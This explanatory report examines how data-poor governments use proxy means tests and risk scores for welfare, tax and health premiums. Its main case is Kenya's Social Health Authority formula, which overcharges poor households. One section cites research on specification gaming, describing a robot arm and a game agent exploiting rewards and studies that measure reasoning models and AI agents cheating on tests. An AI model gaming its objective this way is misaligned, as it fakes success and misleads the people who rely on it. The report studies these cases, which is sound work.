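# Specification gaming when governments with little data use AI to target welfare, collect tax and score credit

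## Administrative proxies and the meaning of specification gaming

A government needs to know roughly what people earn and own to decide who should receive a cash transfer, what a household owes in tax or whether a farmer is a safe borrower. Many governments have no such records for most of their population, so they use statistical models to predict the missing figures from what officials can observe, such as the material of a roof, a firm's declared imports or the use of a mobile phone. These predictions are often wrong by accident. They also go wrong when someone obtains a good score without the result the score was meant to bring about. AI researchers call this failure specification gaming.

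Kenyans' contributions to public health insurance depend on their income, but the state has no way to look up what many of them earn. More than 80 percent of workers are in the informal sector, without formal tax or employment records, according to the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports. Kenya's health authority therefore predicts their income from 43 facts about the household. In data from a national household survey, Lighthouse Reports found an elderly farmer and his wife in Murang'a County who live in a modest house of brick and iron sheets and drink mostly rainwater. They told survey staff that they sometimes skip meals for lack of food. In the newsroom's reconstruction of the formula, the couple's covered toilet, radio and year of vocational school helped push their predicted income far above what they live on.

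### Why a state turns to proxies

Kenya's position is common. In 2025, 57.9 percent of the world's workers were in informal employment, according to the UN Statistics Division's *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026* (2026). In the least developed countries the share was 88.6 percent, down only slightly from 93.1 percent in 2005. Informal work and missing income records overlap heavily, and a welfare or tax office in these countries often has no record of a person's income to start from. But a street trader may have years of mobile-money receipts, and a salaried teacher may rent out rooms that no tax office knows about.

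A thin-data state is one whose government lacks reliable, recent records of income, sales, property or repayment for most people. Records can be as sparse in a capital city as in a farming county. In *Discretion versus algorithms*, Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr (2026) studied property taxation in Dakar, Senegal's capital, and estimate that the authorities had registered only 15 percent of owners in the study areas. Landlords there mostly let through informal brokers and report nothing. The administration's file of property transfers held about 2,000 transactions from the previous ten years, and the addresses were too vague for the researchers to tell which neighbourhood each property was in.

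Governments with little data can measure living standards and property values directly, but doing so is expensive. Kenya's statisticians recorded the possessions and spending of 17,000 households in detail, which is enough for a survey but far too few to tax the whole country. In Dakar, the government would send certified real estate assessors to every property if it had the money, but assessors need more training and higher pay than the field staff it employs. Asking people what they earn is cheap, but the answers are unreliable when nobody can check them and reporting a low income reduces the bill. Roofing material is easier to check because an enumerator can see it from the road. It is also expensive for the owner to replace, and people with tiled roofs are on average richer than people with iron-sheet roofs.

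The roof then serves as a proxy, an observable quantity that stands in for one that is hard to observe. To decide how much weight to give it, analysts need ground truth for some households, meaning the best available direct measurement of what the proxy stands for. In welfare programmes this is usually consumption, the total value of the goods and services a household uses, because people report their spending more accurately than their earnings. For the property tax, Knebelmann and colleagues used assessors' valuations of 2,289 properties. These were the best measurements available, but each was still one professional's opinion, because the budget in Dakar paid for only one assessor per property.

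A label is the recorded outcome that analysts train a model to predict. In a good survey the label equals the ground truth, but in tax and credit the two often differ. A tax office's label may be the evasion an auditor recorded, and a lender's may be whether a past customer repaid. The tax office then has no labels for unaudited firms, and the lender has none for people it did not lend to. Researchers call such outcomes selective labels.

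### The kinds of system in use

Sixty-two countries had working social registries in 2024. These are databases of households from which several public programmes can draw their beneficiaries. The World Bank's *Social Registries as Digital Platforms for Inclusive Service Delivery* (2025) counts 1.1 billion people on file in them. Not every registry scores people by formula, and the count doesn't measure how well the scoring works where it exists.

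The scoring systems that officials and journalists often call AI are mostly simpler than the word suggests. Welfare programs typically use a proxy means test (PMT), a formula that predicts a household's consumption or income from visible traits and possessions. It is usually a linear regression, which multiplies each trait by a fixed weight and adds up the results.

Tax and customs offices also use risk scores, which add points for warning signs. Where an office has no good labels, experts use their judgment to set the points. Knebelmann and colleagues describe Senegal's formula for selecting tax audits as close to this type, since the officials who built it could not observe evasion in advance. A record-matching rule is simpler still. It compares two files, such as a firm's declared sales and its imports recorded by customs, and flags a mismatch.

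Machine learning in the fuller sense, where software finds complicated patterns that no analyst specified, is the least common of these tools. *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection*, a working paper on Bangladesh and Togo, covers one use, predicting poverty from mobile phone data.

Sources differ on whether proxy means tests count as machine learning. United Nations University classes them as rule-based systems, separate from machine-learning models that learn their rules from data, while Lighthouse Reports calls linear regression a simple form of machine learning. Both descriptions fit, because a computer estimates the weights from a survey and the formula then stays fixed until someone estimates it again.

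### Specification gaming, and why a regression does not do it

Specification gaming is a term from reinforcement learning, in which a program receives numerical rewards for its actions and comes to repeat those that earned more. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, defined it as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". They had collected about 60 examples. In one, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over, which raised its bottom face and earned the reward without stacking anything. In another, a program steering a boat in a racing game received extra reward for hitting green blocks along the course, and it kept circling through the same blocks without finishing the race.

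Krakovna and colleagues blame the reward that the designers wrote, not the learning algorithm, which worked correctly. Better algorithms therefore make a careless specification more harmful, because a weak learner would never have found the loophole.

Research has since moved from toy robots to language models. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) defines gaming as an action that scores highly but that the model's developers or users did not intend. Every leading model tested gamed at least some of the time in most of the paper's eight settings. In four pairs of open models, the version with additional reinforcement learning for reasoning gamed 32 to 170 percent more often than the version without it. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a newer and harder set of tests with opportunities to cheat,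 and measured overall cheating rates from 11 to 78 percent across nine AI agents.

None of this describes what happens inside a proxy means test. Ordinary least squares, the standard way to fit a linear regression, starts from a survey that contains both the proxies and the label for each household, and finds the weights b that minimize the sum of squared errors:

Σᵢ (yᵢ − b₀ − b₁xᵢ₁ − … − bₖxᵢₖ)²

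Here yᵢ is the label for household i (in Kenya, the logarithm of consumption per person) and xᵢ₁ to xᵢₖ are its proxies. Solving a set of linear equations once gives the coefficients. The Lego arm learned to exploit its reward because training tried many movements and reinforced the ones that earned reward. A regression doesn't try out actions, and nothing it computes can alter a household's roof or the survey's record of what the household spent. More flexible machine-learning models fit more complicated curves, but they also only make predictions.

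A regression can meet its literal specification, a small squared error, while the wrong people get the benefit, and this satisfies the 2020 definition word for word. But the regression did not search for the gap between the specification and the goal. The designers created that gap when they chose what to minimize, and the remedy is to minimize something else or find better proxies. Any active search for loopholes comes from people. In government, then, specification gaming means scoring well on the stated measure without achieving the goal it was meant to serve, and it is always necessary to ask who is doing it.

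### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Social scientists described the human version of specification gaming long before AI researchers did. In the early 1970s central banks began to target the money supply to control inflation, and each country picked the measure of money that had moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, especially for the measures the banks had picked. The British economist Charles Goodhart remarked at a conference in Sydney that any statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone tries to use it for control, as he recalled in his encyclopedia entry *Goodhart's law* (2018). The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the law its popular form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

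Campbell's law, named after the American psychologist Donald Campbell, holds that the more an authority relies on a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more people will be tempted to corrupt the indicator, and the more the indicator will distort the activity it was supposed to monitor. One of Campbell's examples was the share of crimes that a police force solves. A force under pressure to raise that share can do so by not recording complaints it does not expect to solve.

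Neither law is a theorem, and Goodhart called his a throwaway line based on limited observation. Later work, including *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018), has separated several mechanisms that share the name. For a proxy score, the laws are better read as a warning that applies more to some questions than to others. Few families will tear off a tiled roof to qualify for a transfer, but leaving a radio off a form takes no effort, so the link between reported radios and income is more likely to weaken once people know that radios count.

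### Who games what

Four different things can go wrong with a proxy score, and in only three of them does anybody game anything.

Even when nobody cheats, the fault may lie in the model's own objective. Squared error on the logarithm of consumption penalizes a prediction that is 50 percent too high equally for a family that skips meals and a family with two cars, and it doesn't measure whether help reaches the right people. Kenya's health premiums, for example, are based on a formula that fits the survey moderately well but still overestimates the consumption of most of the poorest households.

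Applicants can change what the formula scores. A woman who guesses that owning a radio counts against her may leave it off the form, or she may sell it before the enumerator comes. Lying doesn't change how well off she is, but if she sells the radio, her answer is true and she has to do without it. Kenya's health authority relies on an online form that people fill in themselves, though it told journalists that it tries to get the answers from government databases instead.

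Local officials in Colombia changed households' poverty scores, and officials can make such changes without the applicant's knowledge. But a wrong entry doesn't prove gaming. In Dakar, field staff recorded property characteristics so inaccurately that a valuation formula using their entries did worse than one using only data collected remotely. The staff also undervalued expensive houses when they used their own judgment, but Knebelmann and colleagues found that this was mostly due to ignorance. The staff undervalued such houses from photographs too, in an exercise where they had nothing to gain.

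The agency that runs the system also chooses how to measure its success, and can change that measure later. According to Goodhart's entry, authorities that set a target often feel an incentive to show that they have met it, and may be lenient with people who manipulate the outcome so that they can claim success. For example, a welfare office that set out to reach the poorest fifth of the population can instead report how many households it has registered.

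These failures can look alike in the data. Suppose that suspiciously many households score just inside the cutoff for a benefit. Applicants may have misreported their circumstances, an enumerator may have coached them, or someone in the mayor's office may have edited the file afterwards. Refitting the model with a different measure of error would not correct the edited file, and a formula that misjudges honest answers would still do so after an inspection of the enumerators.

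## How a proxy means test predicts income, and why it overcharges the poor

A proxy means test can misjudge a family's income even when the family answers every question truthfully. It tends to overestimate the income of the poorest households and underestimate that of the richest. This error results from how least squares works, so better enumerators would not change it.

### From a survey to a score

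Brown, Ravallion and van de Walle trace the idea of scoring households on visible traits to Chilean social policy in the 1980s in *A Poor Means Test?* (2016). The term "proxy means test" seems to come from Margaret Grosh and Judy Baker of the World Bank, who used it in 1995. Grosh had already compared social programmes across Latin America and favoured such formulas because they were best at keeping benefits from people who were not poor.

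A proxy means test starts with a household survey of consumption, family size, schooling, housing and possessions. Analysts divide each household's consumption by the number of people in it and take the logarithm, so that a few very rich households do not dominate the fit. On a log scale, going from 5,000 to 10,000 shillings counts as much as going from 50,000 to 100,000, because both are doublings. Analysts then use least squares to find a weight for each trait.

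For everyone outside the survey, officials collect only the traits. Suppose a formula with invented weights starts from 8.5, adds 0.25 for a tiled roof and 0.10 for a radio, and subtracts 0.15 for each person after the first. A family of four with an iron-sheet roof and a radio scores 8.5 + 0.10 − 0.45 = 8.15. Undoing the logarithm gives about 3,460 shillings a month per person, or 13,850 for the family. A cash-transfer programme would compare the prediction with an eligibility threshold, the score at which a household gains or loses a benefit. A health insurer that charges 2.75 percent, as Kenya's does, would bill this family 381 shillings a month, or 489 if the roof were tiled.

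### Why the predictions crowd toward the average

Two families with the same roof, radio and schooling can live very differently, perhaps because one has a sick child and the other gets money from a brother abroad. The formula predicts the same income for both, and the prediction that minimizes squared error is the average for families with those traits. A family much poorer than the rest of the country is usually also poorer than others who share its traits, so the average overstates its income.

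How large the overstatement is depends on R-squared, the share of the variation in an outcome that a model explains, from 0 to 1. Write y for a household's true log consumption, ŷ for the prediction and e for the error, so that y = ŷ + e. Least squares leaves the error uncorrelated with the prediction, since otherwise some change in the weights would reduce the squared error further. Therefore

Cov(ŷ, y) = Cov(ŷ, ŷ + e) = Var(ŷ)

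and the slope of the line that relates predicted to true log consumption is

Cov(ŷ, y) / Var(y) = Var(ŷ) / Var(y) = R²

When a household's true log consumption is one unit higher, its prediction is only R² units higher on average. With an R² of 0.46, a household 1.5 standard deviations below the mean gets a prediction that is, on average, only 0.46 × 1.5 = 0.69 standard deviations below it. With an R² of 0.66, the prediction would be 0.99 below. Statisticians call this regression toward the mean. These averages are exact when the values follow bell curves and approximate otherwise.

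If one standard deviation is 0.6 log units, a plausible but assumed figure, the prediction for the household in the first case is 0.49 log units too high. A charge proportional to predicted consumption would then be about 1.6 times what it should be. A household equally far above the mean would pay about three-fifths of what it should.

An official who audits the formula in the usual way may see nothing wrong. If he takes all the households with a predicted consumption of 5,000 shillings, their actual consumption averages about 5,000 on the log scale. The bias appears only when he takes the households that are actually poor and finds that the formula's predictions for them are too high on average. Both calculations are correct, but only the second measures the error that affects poor families' bills.

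### How exclusion errors follow

The exclusion error rate is the share of poor people whom the system classes as not poor. An inclusion error is a non-poor household classed as poor, and studies calculate the rate of these errors differently. Lighthouse Reports divides the number of errors by all non-poor households, while *Enhancing Poverty Targeting with Spatial Machine Learning* (Gonzales Martinez and Cooray, 2025) divides it by all households the model selects. The rest of this section uses the second definition, so an inclusion error rate of 40 percent means that four in ten selected households are not poor.

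A simple calculation shows how much error the pull toward the average produces even when no household lies and no official alters a file. Suppose log consumption and its predictions follow bell curves, R-squared is 0.46, and a fifth of households fall below the poverty line. Because predictions are less spread out than true values, only about 11 percent of households have a prediction below the line. The formula misses about 65 percent of the poor, and about a third of the households it selects are not poor.

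A programme can reduce exclusion errors by ignoring the poverty line and selecting the lowest-scoring fifth of households. The exclusion error rate then falls to about 45 percent, but the inclusion error rate is 45 percent. The remaining errors occur because the proxies lack some of the information needed to predict income, and moving the cutoff only trades one type of error for the other.

Real formulas perform about as badly. Brown and colleagues tested several versions on household surveys from nine African countries. The basic version had average error rates of about 72 percent for exclusion and 37 percent for inclusion, according to Yamin (2026) in *Poverty Targeting with Imperfect Information*. It roughly halved the inclusion error rate compared with an equal payment to everyone, as its supporters promise. But Brown and colleagues write that the method "helps exclude the poor as well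 as the non-poor". They point out that a formula could in theory predict that nobody lives below a poverty line when a sizeable part of the population does.

The formula can also miss a sudden loss of income, because most proxies describe things a household acquired over years, such as a house or an education. A builder who lost his job last month still has the same house and schooling, so his score stays the same.

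### Kenya's health premiums

Kenya's Social Health Authority replaced the state hospital insurer in October 2024. Employers deduct 2.75 percent of gross pay from salaried workers, with a minimum of 300 shillings a month. Other households answer a questionnaire, often with the help of a volunteer health worker, and owe 2.75 percent of the income that the formula predicts, with the same minimum. The state pays for households it classes as indigent, and KEMRI-Wellcome's *Identifying the Poor for Health Insurance Subsidies* (2024) describes proxy means testing as the way to identify these households too. An overestimate can therefore raise a poor family's bill or deny a destitute family free coverage.

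The government published a formula in the official gazette in March 2024, but it used general notation and did not list the questions. Brian Lishenga, who chairs an association of private hospitals, told reporters that it "could as well have been written in ancient Egyptian". His remark appears in the full investigation by Africa Uncensored, Lighthouse Reports and the Guardian, which came out in May 2026. The Kenyan magazine The Elephant also carried the investigation.

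Africa Uncensored asked the Authority for the model's formula, variables and weights in August 2025, got no answer, and complained to the ombudsman, who ordered the Authority to reply. In November the Authority disclosed the variables and the form of the regression but not the weights, so the reporters had to rebuild the model to test it. They obtained the survey on which the Authority had fitted its model, the 2021 Kenyan Continuous Household Survey, and matched its questions to the 43 variables. They separated urban from rural households, because the Authority uses different weights for each, and fitted an ordinary least squares regression to a randomly chosen 80 percent of each group. They then predicted consumption for the other 20 percent and compared the predictions with the consumption recorded in the survey.

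The model's R-squared was 0.66 for urban households and 0.46 for rural ones, in line with similar formulas elsewhere. Its errors fit the pattern expected from the algebra. It overpredicted consumption for 80 percent of the poorest households and was right for 16 percent, while it underpredicted consumption for more than 60 percent of the richest. It placed 39 percent of households in the bottom 40 percent (roughly the share below Kenya's poverty line) above that group, and more than half of those in the bottom quarter above that quarter.

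Poor families fare worst when they have traits that go with higher consumption on average, because the model does not adjust for families that have those traits and are poor anyway. Lighthouse Reports found more exclusion errors among poor households that had electricity, whose head had finished secondary school, or who lived in a better-off county. One woman in the survey, a farmhand in Meru County who lives alone and usually walks four kilometres to work, said she eats less than she would like. The model put her income at nearly twice its real level, partly because she has electricity and finished high school. For the elderly couple in Murang'a who skip meals, the predicted premium was more than 2.5 times too high.

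The reconstruction can only approximate the system in use because it lacks the Authority's own weights. The Authority may also have cleaned the data differently or adjusted the predictions afterwards, and such an adjustment could lower the charges for the poorest households. Still, the reconstruction seems close. Its R-squared values resemble those in an academic paper on the same survey, co-written by someone who helped with the Authority's early design. Academics at the University of Kent, Georgetown and Delft also reviewed the reconstruction, according to Lighthouse Reports' *How Kenya Used a Predictive Algorithm to Transfer Health Costs* (2026). The exact percentages might change with the real weights, but the direction of the errors would not unless the Authority corrects for it later, because any least squares model with an R-squared well below 1 errs in the same direction.

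The test also used survey answers, which did not determine anyone's premium. It therefore measures how the formula treats respondents who had no reason to give false answers, and actual bills could be better or worse.

### A warning before launch and a repair that did not work

The Authority had hired IDinsight, an international data consultancy, to evaluate the model, and IDinsight reported most of these problems to it at the end of September 2024, days before the launch. IDinsight called the system "inequitable, particularly for low-income households". It said the survey included too many middle-income families and very few from the poorest areas, and that the data had been collected before several economic shocks. Without new data, it wrote, the system was "highly likely to miscalculate" what people should pay.

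New national data did not exist, so IDinsight proposed a different model. It would first sort households into low, middle and high income using logistic regression, which predicts the probability of belonging to a category. Separate equations for each tier would then place each household in a narrower income band. Fixed rules would override some results. For example, a household whose head was retired, a housewife or out of work would go straight into the band from 5,000 to 10,000 shillings. IDinsight estimated that predictions for low-income households would improve by 7 percent, but it declined to guarantee any overall improvement.

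When the journalists built this model and ran it on the 2021 survey, it put 47 percent of low-income households in the correct band, against 54 percent for the plain regression. Some households that should have paid the 300-shilling minimum faced charges of 800 or more. The two findings don't strictly contradict each other, because IDinsight had collected some data of its own and the journalists tested on the old survey. Neither side had a current, representative survey that could show which result holds for the country.

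Earlier results from Brown and colleagues gave reason to doubt a model that begins by sorting people into categories. When they replaced consumption with a yes-or-no label for poverty, targeting errors were substantially higher in every case. A category doesn't record how far a family is from its boundary, so a family just above the bottom of the middle tier counts the same as one near the top. In the two-step design, the second step also can't move a poor family back down if the first step put it in the middle tier.

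It is unclear whether the Authority ever used the revised model. IDinsight handed over the code before the launch, but more than a year later the Authority told the journalists that it was using the regression.

### The Authority's reply

The Authority responded on 6 May 2026. According to Nyambura (2026), in *SHA defends means-testing tool amid scrutiny over healthcare premiums*, 45 percent of the informal-sector households the Authority had assessed owed between 300 and 500 shillings a month, 47 percent owed between 501 and 850, and only 0.4 percent owed more than 3,500. The Authority said it groups households into bands and charges the lowest rate in each, which protects people whose income the model overestimates. In its statement, reported by Nairobi Leo, it contrasted this with the old insurer's flat fee of 500 shillings for informal workers. That fee was 5 percent of income for someone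 earning 10,000 shillings a month, while a person earning a million paid 1,700, or 0.17 percent.

The comparison with the old fund is partly fair, because a charge proportional to income is less regressive than a flat fee, even if the income estimates are rough. But the shares by band show only what the Authority charges, and the complaint is that the charges do not match people's actual incomes. At 2.75 percent, a bill of 850 shillings implies a household income of about 31,000 a month. A family that really has 10,000 would pay 8.5 percent of its income and still count among the 92 percent in the Authority's favour. The minimum charge is regressive even when the prediction is correct, since a household on 5,000 shillings a month that pays 300 gives up 6 percent of its income.

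Basing premiums on the bottom of each income band helps households that are overcharged, but it also gives a discount to those whose income the model has underestimated. It therefore lowers premiums overall without matching them more closely to each family's means.

The system was still in place six months later. Deputy President Kithure Kindiki had promised a review of the tool in 2025 after members of parliament complained, as Kenyans.co.ke's *DP Kindiki Reveals Fresh Review of SHA Contributions After MPs' Outcry* reported. In late November 2026 informal households still had to answer the questionnaire when they registered, and the rate and minimum had not changed, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026). President William Ruto had just told parliament that 33.7 million people were registered, but far fewer pay. At the end of March 2026 the scheme had 16.8 million principal members, 12.6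 million of them in the informal sector, and only 4.78 million active contributors in total. If all 4.2 million formal-sector members were paying through their employers, fewer than 5 percent of informal members were paying. High premiums may not be the only reason, since people also avoid insurers they distrust. On 16 November the Authority began a month of door-to-door visits to register people and improve compliance, with offers of flexible payment, allAfrica reported.

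### An error in shillings and an error in harm

Suppose the formula predicts a monthly income of 24,000 shillings for a family that makes 12,000, and 100,000 for a family that makes 200,000. Each prediction is off by a factor of two, so the regression penalizes both errors equally. The poorer family owes 660 shillings instead of 330, and the richer one owes 2,750 instead of 5,500.

The insurance fund loses about eight times as much on the second mistake as it gains on the first. For the poorer family, the extra 330 shillings may be money it needs for food, and people who do not pay risk being turned away from hospital. Peris Nduta, who washed clothes for a living in Nairobi, registered only after she broke her leg in a fall. The tool set her premium at 650 shillings a month, and she was told to pay for a full year, 7,800 shillings, before an operation. Friends raised less than half of it.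 She did get the operation but could not keep up the payments afterwards.

David Khaoya, a health economist who worked on the early design for the consultancy Palladium, told the journalists that the government chose to classify rich households correctly and accept more overcharging of the poor. He said a rich person whose bill is too low "will never own up", whereas a poor person whose bill is too high has a reason to appeal. The reasoning is understandable, but the choice leaves the work of correcting the model to the people least able to do it.

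This choice is also hard to find in the formula that the Authority disclosed. Ordinary least squares has no setting that favours accuracy for the rich, and the reconstruction undercharged most of the richest households as well. If the government acted on such a preference, it must have used an adjustment or cutoff that it has not published. One anonymous engineer said that after the first revenue projections the government asked whether the model could be given a "higher yield". That is only one account, but it suggests another objective, raising more revenue, that has nothing to do with accuracy.

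Governments save money when a benefit formula misses a poor family, and spend more when it wrongly includes a family that isn't poor. Brown and colleagues note that governments and international lenders worried about budgets have therefore put more weight on inclusion errors. In Kenya the incentive comes from revenue, because a poor household classed as better off owes a larger premium, at least on paper.

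Under the Government of Kenya's *Social Health Insurance Act 2023* (2023), means testing is supposed to determine whether a household can pay its premium. Even a perfect prediction of consumption would not be enough to determine this, because two families may consume the same amount while one has nothing left after rent and school fees.

### Changing what the formula minimizes

An obvious remedy is to make overprediction cost more. Quantile regression does this by charging each error at a different rate according to its direction. For a chosen quantile τ between 0 and 1, and a prediction q, the penalty is

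τ (y − q) if y is above q, and (1 − τ)(q − y) if y is below it

With τ at 0.2, an overprediction counts four times as much as an underprediction of the same size. The best prediction is then the income that only a fifth of families with the same traits fall below, rather than the average for those families.

If errors follow a bell curve with the same spread for everyone, and R-squared is 0.46, this lowers every household's prediction by 0.62 standard deviations, including the richest household's. The prediction for the household 1.5 standard deviations below the mean becomes much more accurate, at 1.31 below. Under the earlier assumption about spread, all bills drop by about 31 percent. If the insurer needs the same revenue, it must raise its rate from 2.75 to about 4 percent, and each household then owes what it owed at the start (leaving the minimum charge aside). A cash programme with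 a fixed number of places would also pick the same families as before, because their order has not changed.

Changing the loss function changes who receives aid only if consumption varies more within some kinds of household than within others. For example, rural homes with electricity might belong to shopkeepers or farmhands, while homes without it are more uniformly poor. Predicting a low quantile of consumption rather than the average then lowers the prediction more for homes with electricity, so the farmhands among them are more likely to qualify.

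Real surveys contain such differences, and the method helps somewhat. *A poor means test?* (Brown, Ravallion and van de Walle, 2018) concludes that quantile regression and other methods focused on the poor generally do better than the standard formula. But an earlier working paper version of the study simulated a budget large enough to end poverty if officials knew everyone's consumption, and none of the targeting methods tested brought the poverty rate below about three-quarters of its initial level. The very poorest were the hardest to reach.

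*What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (Sahoo, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2026) uses surveys from 34 countries to learn transfer amounts directly, rather than predicting consumption first and then setting transfers. Who gets paid depends heavily on which measure of poverty is minimized. The cheapest way to reduce the number of people below a poverty line is to pay those just under it and give the poorest nothing. Software that minimizes this number will tend to do that, which comes closer to specification gaming than anything in an ordinary regression. The researchers therefore preferred to minimize the poverty gap, the total amount by which people fall short of the line.

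The solution again uses quantiles. An extra shilling reduces the gap only if the household is still poor when it arrives. The transfer t to a household with traits x should therefore grow until the chance that the household is still below the line z has fallen to a common level λ, which depends on the budget:

t(x) = z − q_λ(x), or zero if that is negative

where q_λ(x) is the consumption level that a share λ of households with those traits fall below. Households whose traits go with deeper poverty receive more. This policy was at least as cheap as the headcount policy even at reducing the headcount, partly because quantiles are easier to learn from survey data than the densities that the headcount policy needs.

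By these estimates, reducing extreme poverty to 1 percent in the 34 countries would cost 211 billion dollars a year, 4.0 times what the same reduction in the poverty gap would cost with perfect information. In this exercise, the size and variety of payments mattered more than the formula that ranked households. Giving every recipient the same amount raised the cost by 39 percent, but as long as that amount was the right size, choosing recipients with an ordinary proxy means test worked about as well as using the optimized rule.

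Yamin changes only how the government uses the predictions. Most programmes treat each prediction as exact, so in a scheme that pays more to poorer households, much of the budget goes to those with the lowest predictions, some of which are low by chance. His rule discounts each prediction according to how uncertain it is. In simulations with the nine African surveys, it reached about 1.8 times as many poor people on the same budget. That figure overstates the benefit a little, because spreading the budget over more people makes each payment smaller. Achieving the same reduction in the average poverty gap cost only 6.7 percent less. On Yamin's own measure, the squared distance between a household's final income and the poverty line, his rule achieved 24.5 percent of what a government with perfect information could achieve. Treating the regression's predictions as exact achieved 14.6 percent,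 and treating a flexible machine-learning model's predictions as exact achieved 20.7 percent.

Three-quarters of the possible benefit was still out of reach, and changing the penalty function can't make up for missing household data. Better proxies can help. In Indonesia, Gonzales Martinez and Cooray grouped districts by location and fitted a separate model to each group, which cut exclusion errors among the poorest 40 percent to 20 percent, from 28 percent with standard machine-learning models. More survey data also helps, but slowly. When Sahoo and colleagues removed a tenth of the households from their training data, the cost of reaching the poverty target rose by 1 percent, or about 2 billion dollars a year on a 211-billion-dollar programme. Surveys cost far less than the transfers they guide.

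## Scarce, ageing and manipulated ground truth

A proxy means test returns a figure for any household whose traits an official enters, however inaccurate that figure is. Checking its accuracy requires direct measurements of living standards for a sample of households. In many states with little data, the last such measurements are years old and contain errors, and since 2025 there has been less money to replace them.

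### Where labels come from

Most proxy means tests get their labels from consumption surveys, which are slow to carry out. Enumerators ask how much of each item on a long list of foods and other goods the household used over a week, a month or a year, and many countries wait several years between surveys. A census reaches almost everyone, but it typically happens once a decade and rarely covers spending. Researchers who lack consumption data therefore often build a wealth index from possessions. For Mexico, Aiken, Rolf and Blumenstock (2023), in *Fairness and representation in satellite-based poverty maps*, combined twelve assets into one score, weighted to capture as much of the variation in ownership as possible.

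The best-known wealth index comes from the Demographic and Health Surveys (DHS). Since 1984 the programme has surveyed more than 90 countries, roughly every five years and typically with 5,000 to 30,000 households each time, according to Our World in Data's *The Demographic and Health Surveys brought crucial data* (2025). The surveys focus on health and don't measure consumption. The index summarizes a household's possessions and housing, so it is itself a proxy for living standards. Researchers still treat it as ground truth because the surveys ask comparable questions in every country, and the data are free and include an approximate location for each group of households.

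### An interrupted survey programme

According to the DHS Program, the United States paid for most of the Demographic and Health Surveys programme until its support ended in February 2025. Jerving (2026) reported in *Demographic and Health Surveys reemerge with Gates funds after Trump cut* that the government had cancelled a $236.8 million contract with ICF, the American company that runs the surveys. In *Written evidence*, Abdel Ghany (2026) told a UK parliamentary committee that about 60 planned surveys were affected, 25 of them already in progress. In ten countries, including Nigeria, Indonesia and the Democratic Republic of Congo, enumerators had collected all the data but processing was unfinished.

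In July 2025 the Gates Foundation granted ICF 39 million dollars to keep the programme going until June 2028, and Bloomberg Philanthropies added 4 million. The money pays to keep the existing data public and to complete interrupted surveys in fewer than 15 priority countries. The Gates grant comes to about 13 million dollars a year, compared with about 47 million a year under the cancelled contract. ICF has paused the regular revision of its questionnaire, and the programme no longer trains statisticians in the countries it surveys.

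By May 2026 the programme had released six new datasets in six months and had 15 surveys under way, according to PRB's *Charting a Path Forward for the Demographic and Health Surveys Program* (2026). At the end of August, Abdel Ghany wrote that the programme was still looking for donors and had no clear governance structure. A UN task force plans to report on long-term solutions in March 2027, about fifteen months before the Gates funding ends.

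In *A Rapid Assessment of Impact and Resilience on National Statistical Systems*, the same Task Force on Sustainable Demographic and Health Statistics through Surveys (2025) reports on the budgets of national statistical offices. Of the 130 offices it contacted, 68 replied, and 45 of these had lost funding since January 2025, including all 11 respondents from low-income countries. The cuts affected 181 surveys, of which the offices cancelled about one in six and delayed about three in ten. Foreign donors made only some of the cuts, since 71 percent of the affected offices had also lost money from their own governments.

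These figures don't describe all poor countries, as the task force warns. Barely half the offices answered, and offices that had lost most of their staff may have been the least able to fill in a long questionnaire. Poverty statistics were also damaged less than statistics on some other subjects, with three in ten of the affected offices reporting moderate or severe damage.

### Formulas and records that go out of date

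Both the weights and the household records in a proxy means test become outdated. The weights need updating when the link between possessions and consumption changes, for instance when cheap imports let more families afford televisions. A household's record is no longer accurate after a baby is born, a son leaves for the city or the roof falls in.

*Moving targets* (Aiken, Ohlenburg and Blumenstock, 2023) measured both effects with national surveys from four African countries over ten years. With fresh data, inclusion and exclusion error rates averaged 42.4 percent. They rose by 1.7 percentage points for each year without an update. Programmes typically update their data every five to eight years. After eight years, the average error rate would be about 56 percent.

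Old household records did about three times as much damage as old weights, so a ministry that applies a new formula to its existing registry will fix only the smaller part of the problem. Revisiting every household is much more expensive than running a sample survey, but the researchers conclude that most programmes should do both every one to three years, under reasonable assumptions about survey costs and the cost of paying the wrong people.

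After a shock, a model can do much worse than the average decline of 1.7 points a year. In a competition described in the World Bank's *Best within years, wrong across years*, participants trained models on three surveys that included consumption data, then predicted poverty in three newer surveys from which the organizers had removed that data. Participants could check their models against data from 2015 to 2018, but the final test used data from 2022, after the pandemic. Models that relied on standard traits such as housing, education and employment often predicted a fall in poverty when it had risen. For example, if people kept their jobs while real wages collapsed, a model that uses employment as a sign of welfare would predict no change.

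Good results on the earlier data were also of limited help in choosing a model. Nearly half the participants submitted a model that wasn't their best, and of those who could have finished in the top ten, only one did. World Bank researchers attribute failures during shocks to inputs that change slowly, such as housing, so a more sophisticated algorithm would not help. Kenya's health authority fitted its formula on a 2021 survey and can't rule out this kind of error without a newer survey.

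### When the survey itself is wrong

Even a recent survey contains honest mistakes. One person usually answers for the whole household from memory, and may forget a meal eaten at the market or not know what a grown-up son spends.

An experiment in Tanzania in 2007 and 2008 made it possible to measure how such mistakes affect a formula. Researchers randomly assigned about 4,000 households to one of eight consumption questionnaires. Some asked people to recall what they had consumed over a week or more, and others had them keep diaries. In the most reliable version, each person kept a separate diary and an enumerator visited often. Because assignment was random, systematic differences between the answers must come from the questionnaires.

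Gazeaud (2020), in *Proxy Means Testing Vulnerability to Measurement Errors?*, compared formulas fitted on the less reliable answers with one fitted on the best. The errors reduced the formulas' predictive performance by 5 to 27 percent. With a fixed poverty line of 1.25 dollars a day, they increased the number of targeting errors by 10 to 34 percent. But they hardly changed the order in which the formula ranked households. A cash programme that pays the lowest-scoring 30 percent is therefore fairly safe from this problem. Kenya's health insurer is not, because it turns the predicted number of shillings into a bill. (The error might even favour its members, since forgotten consumption makes predicted incomes lower.)

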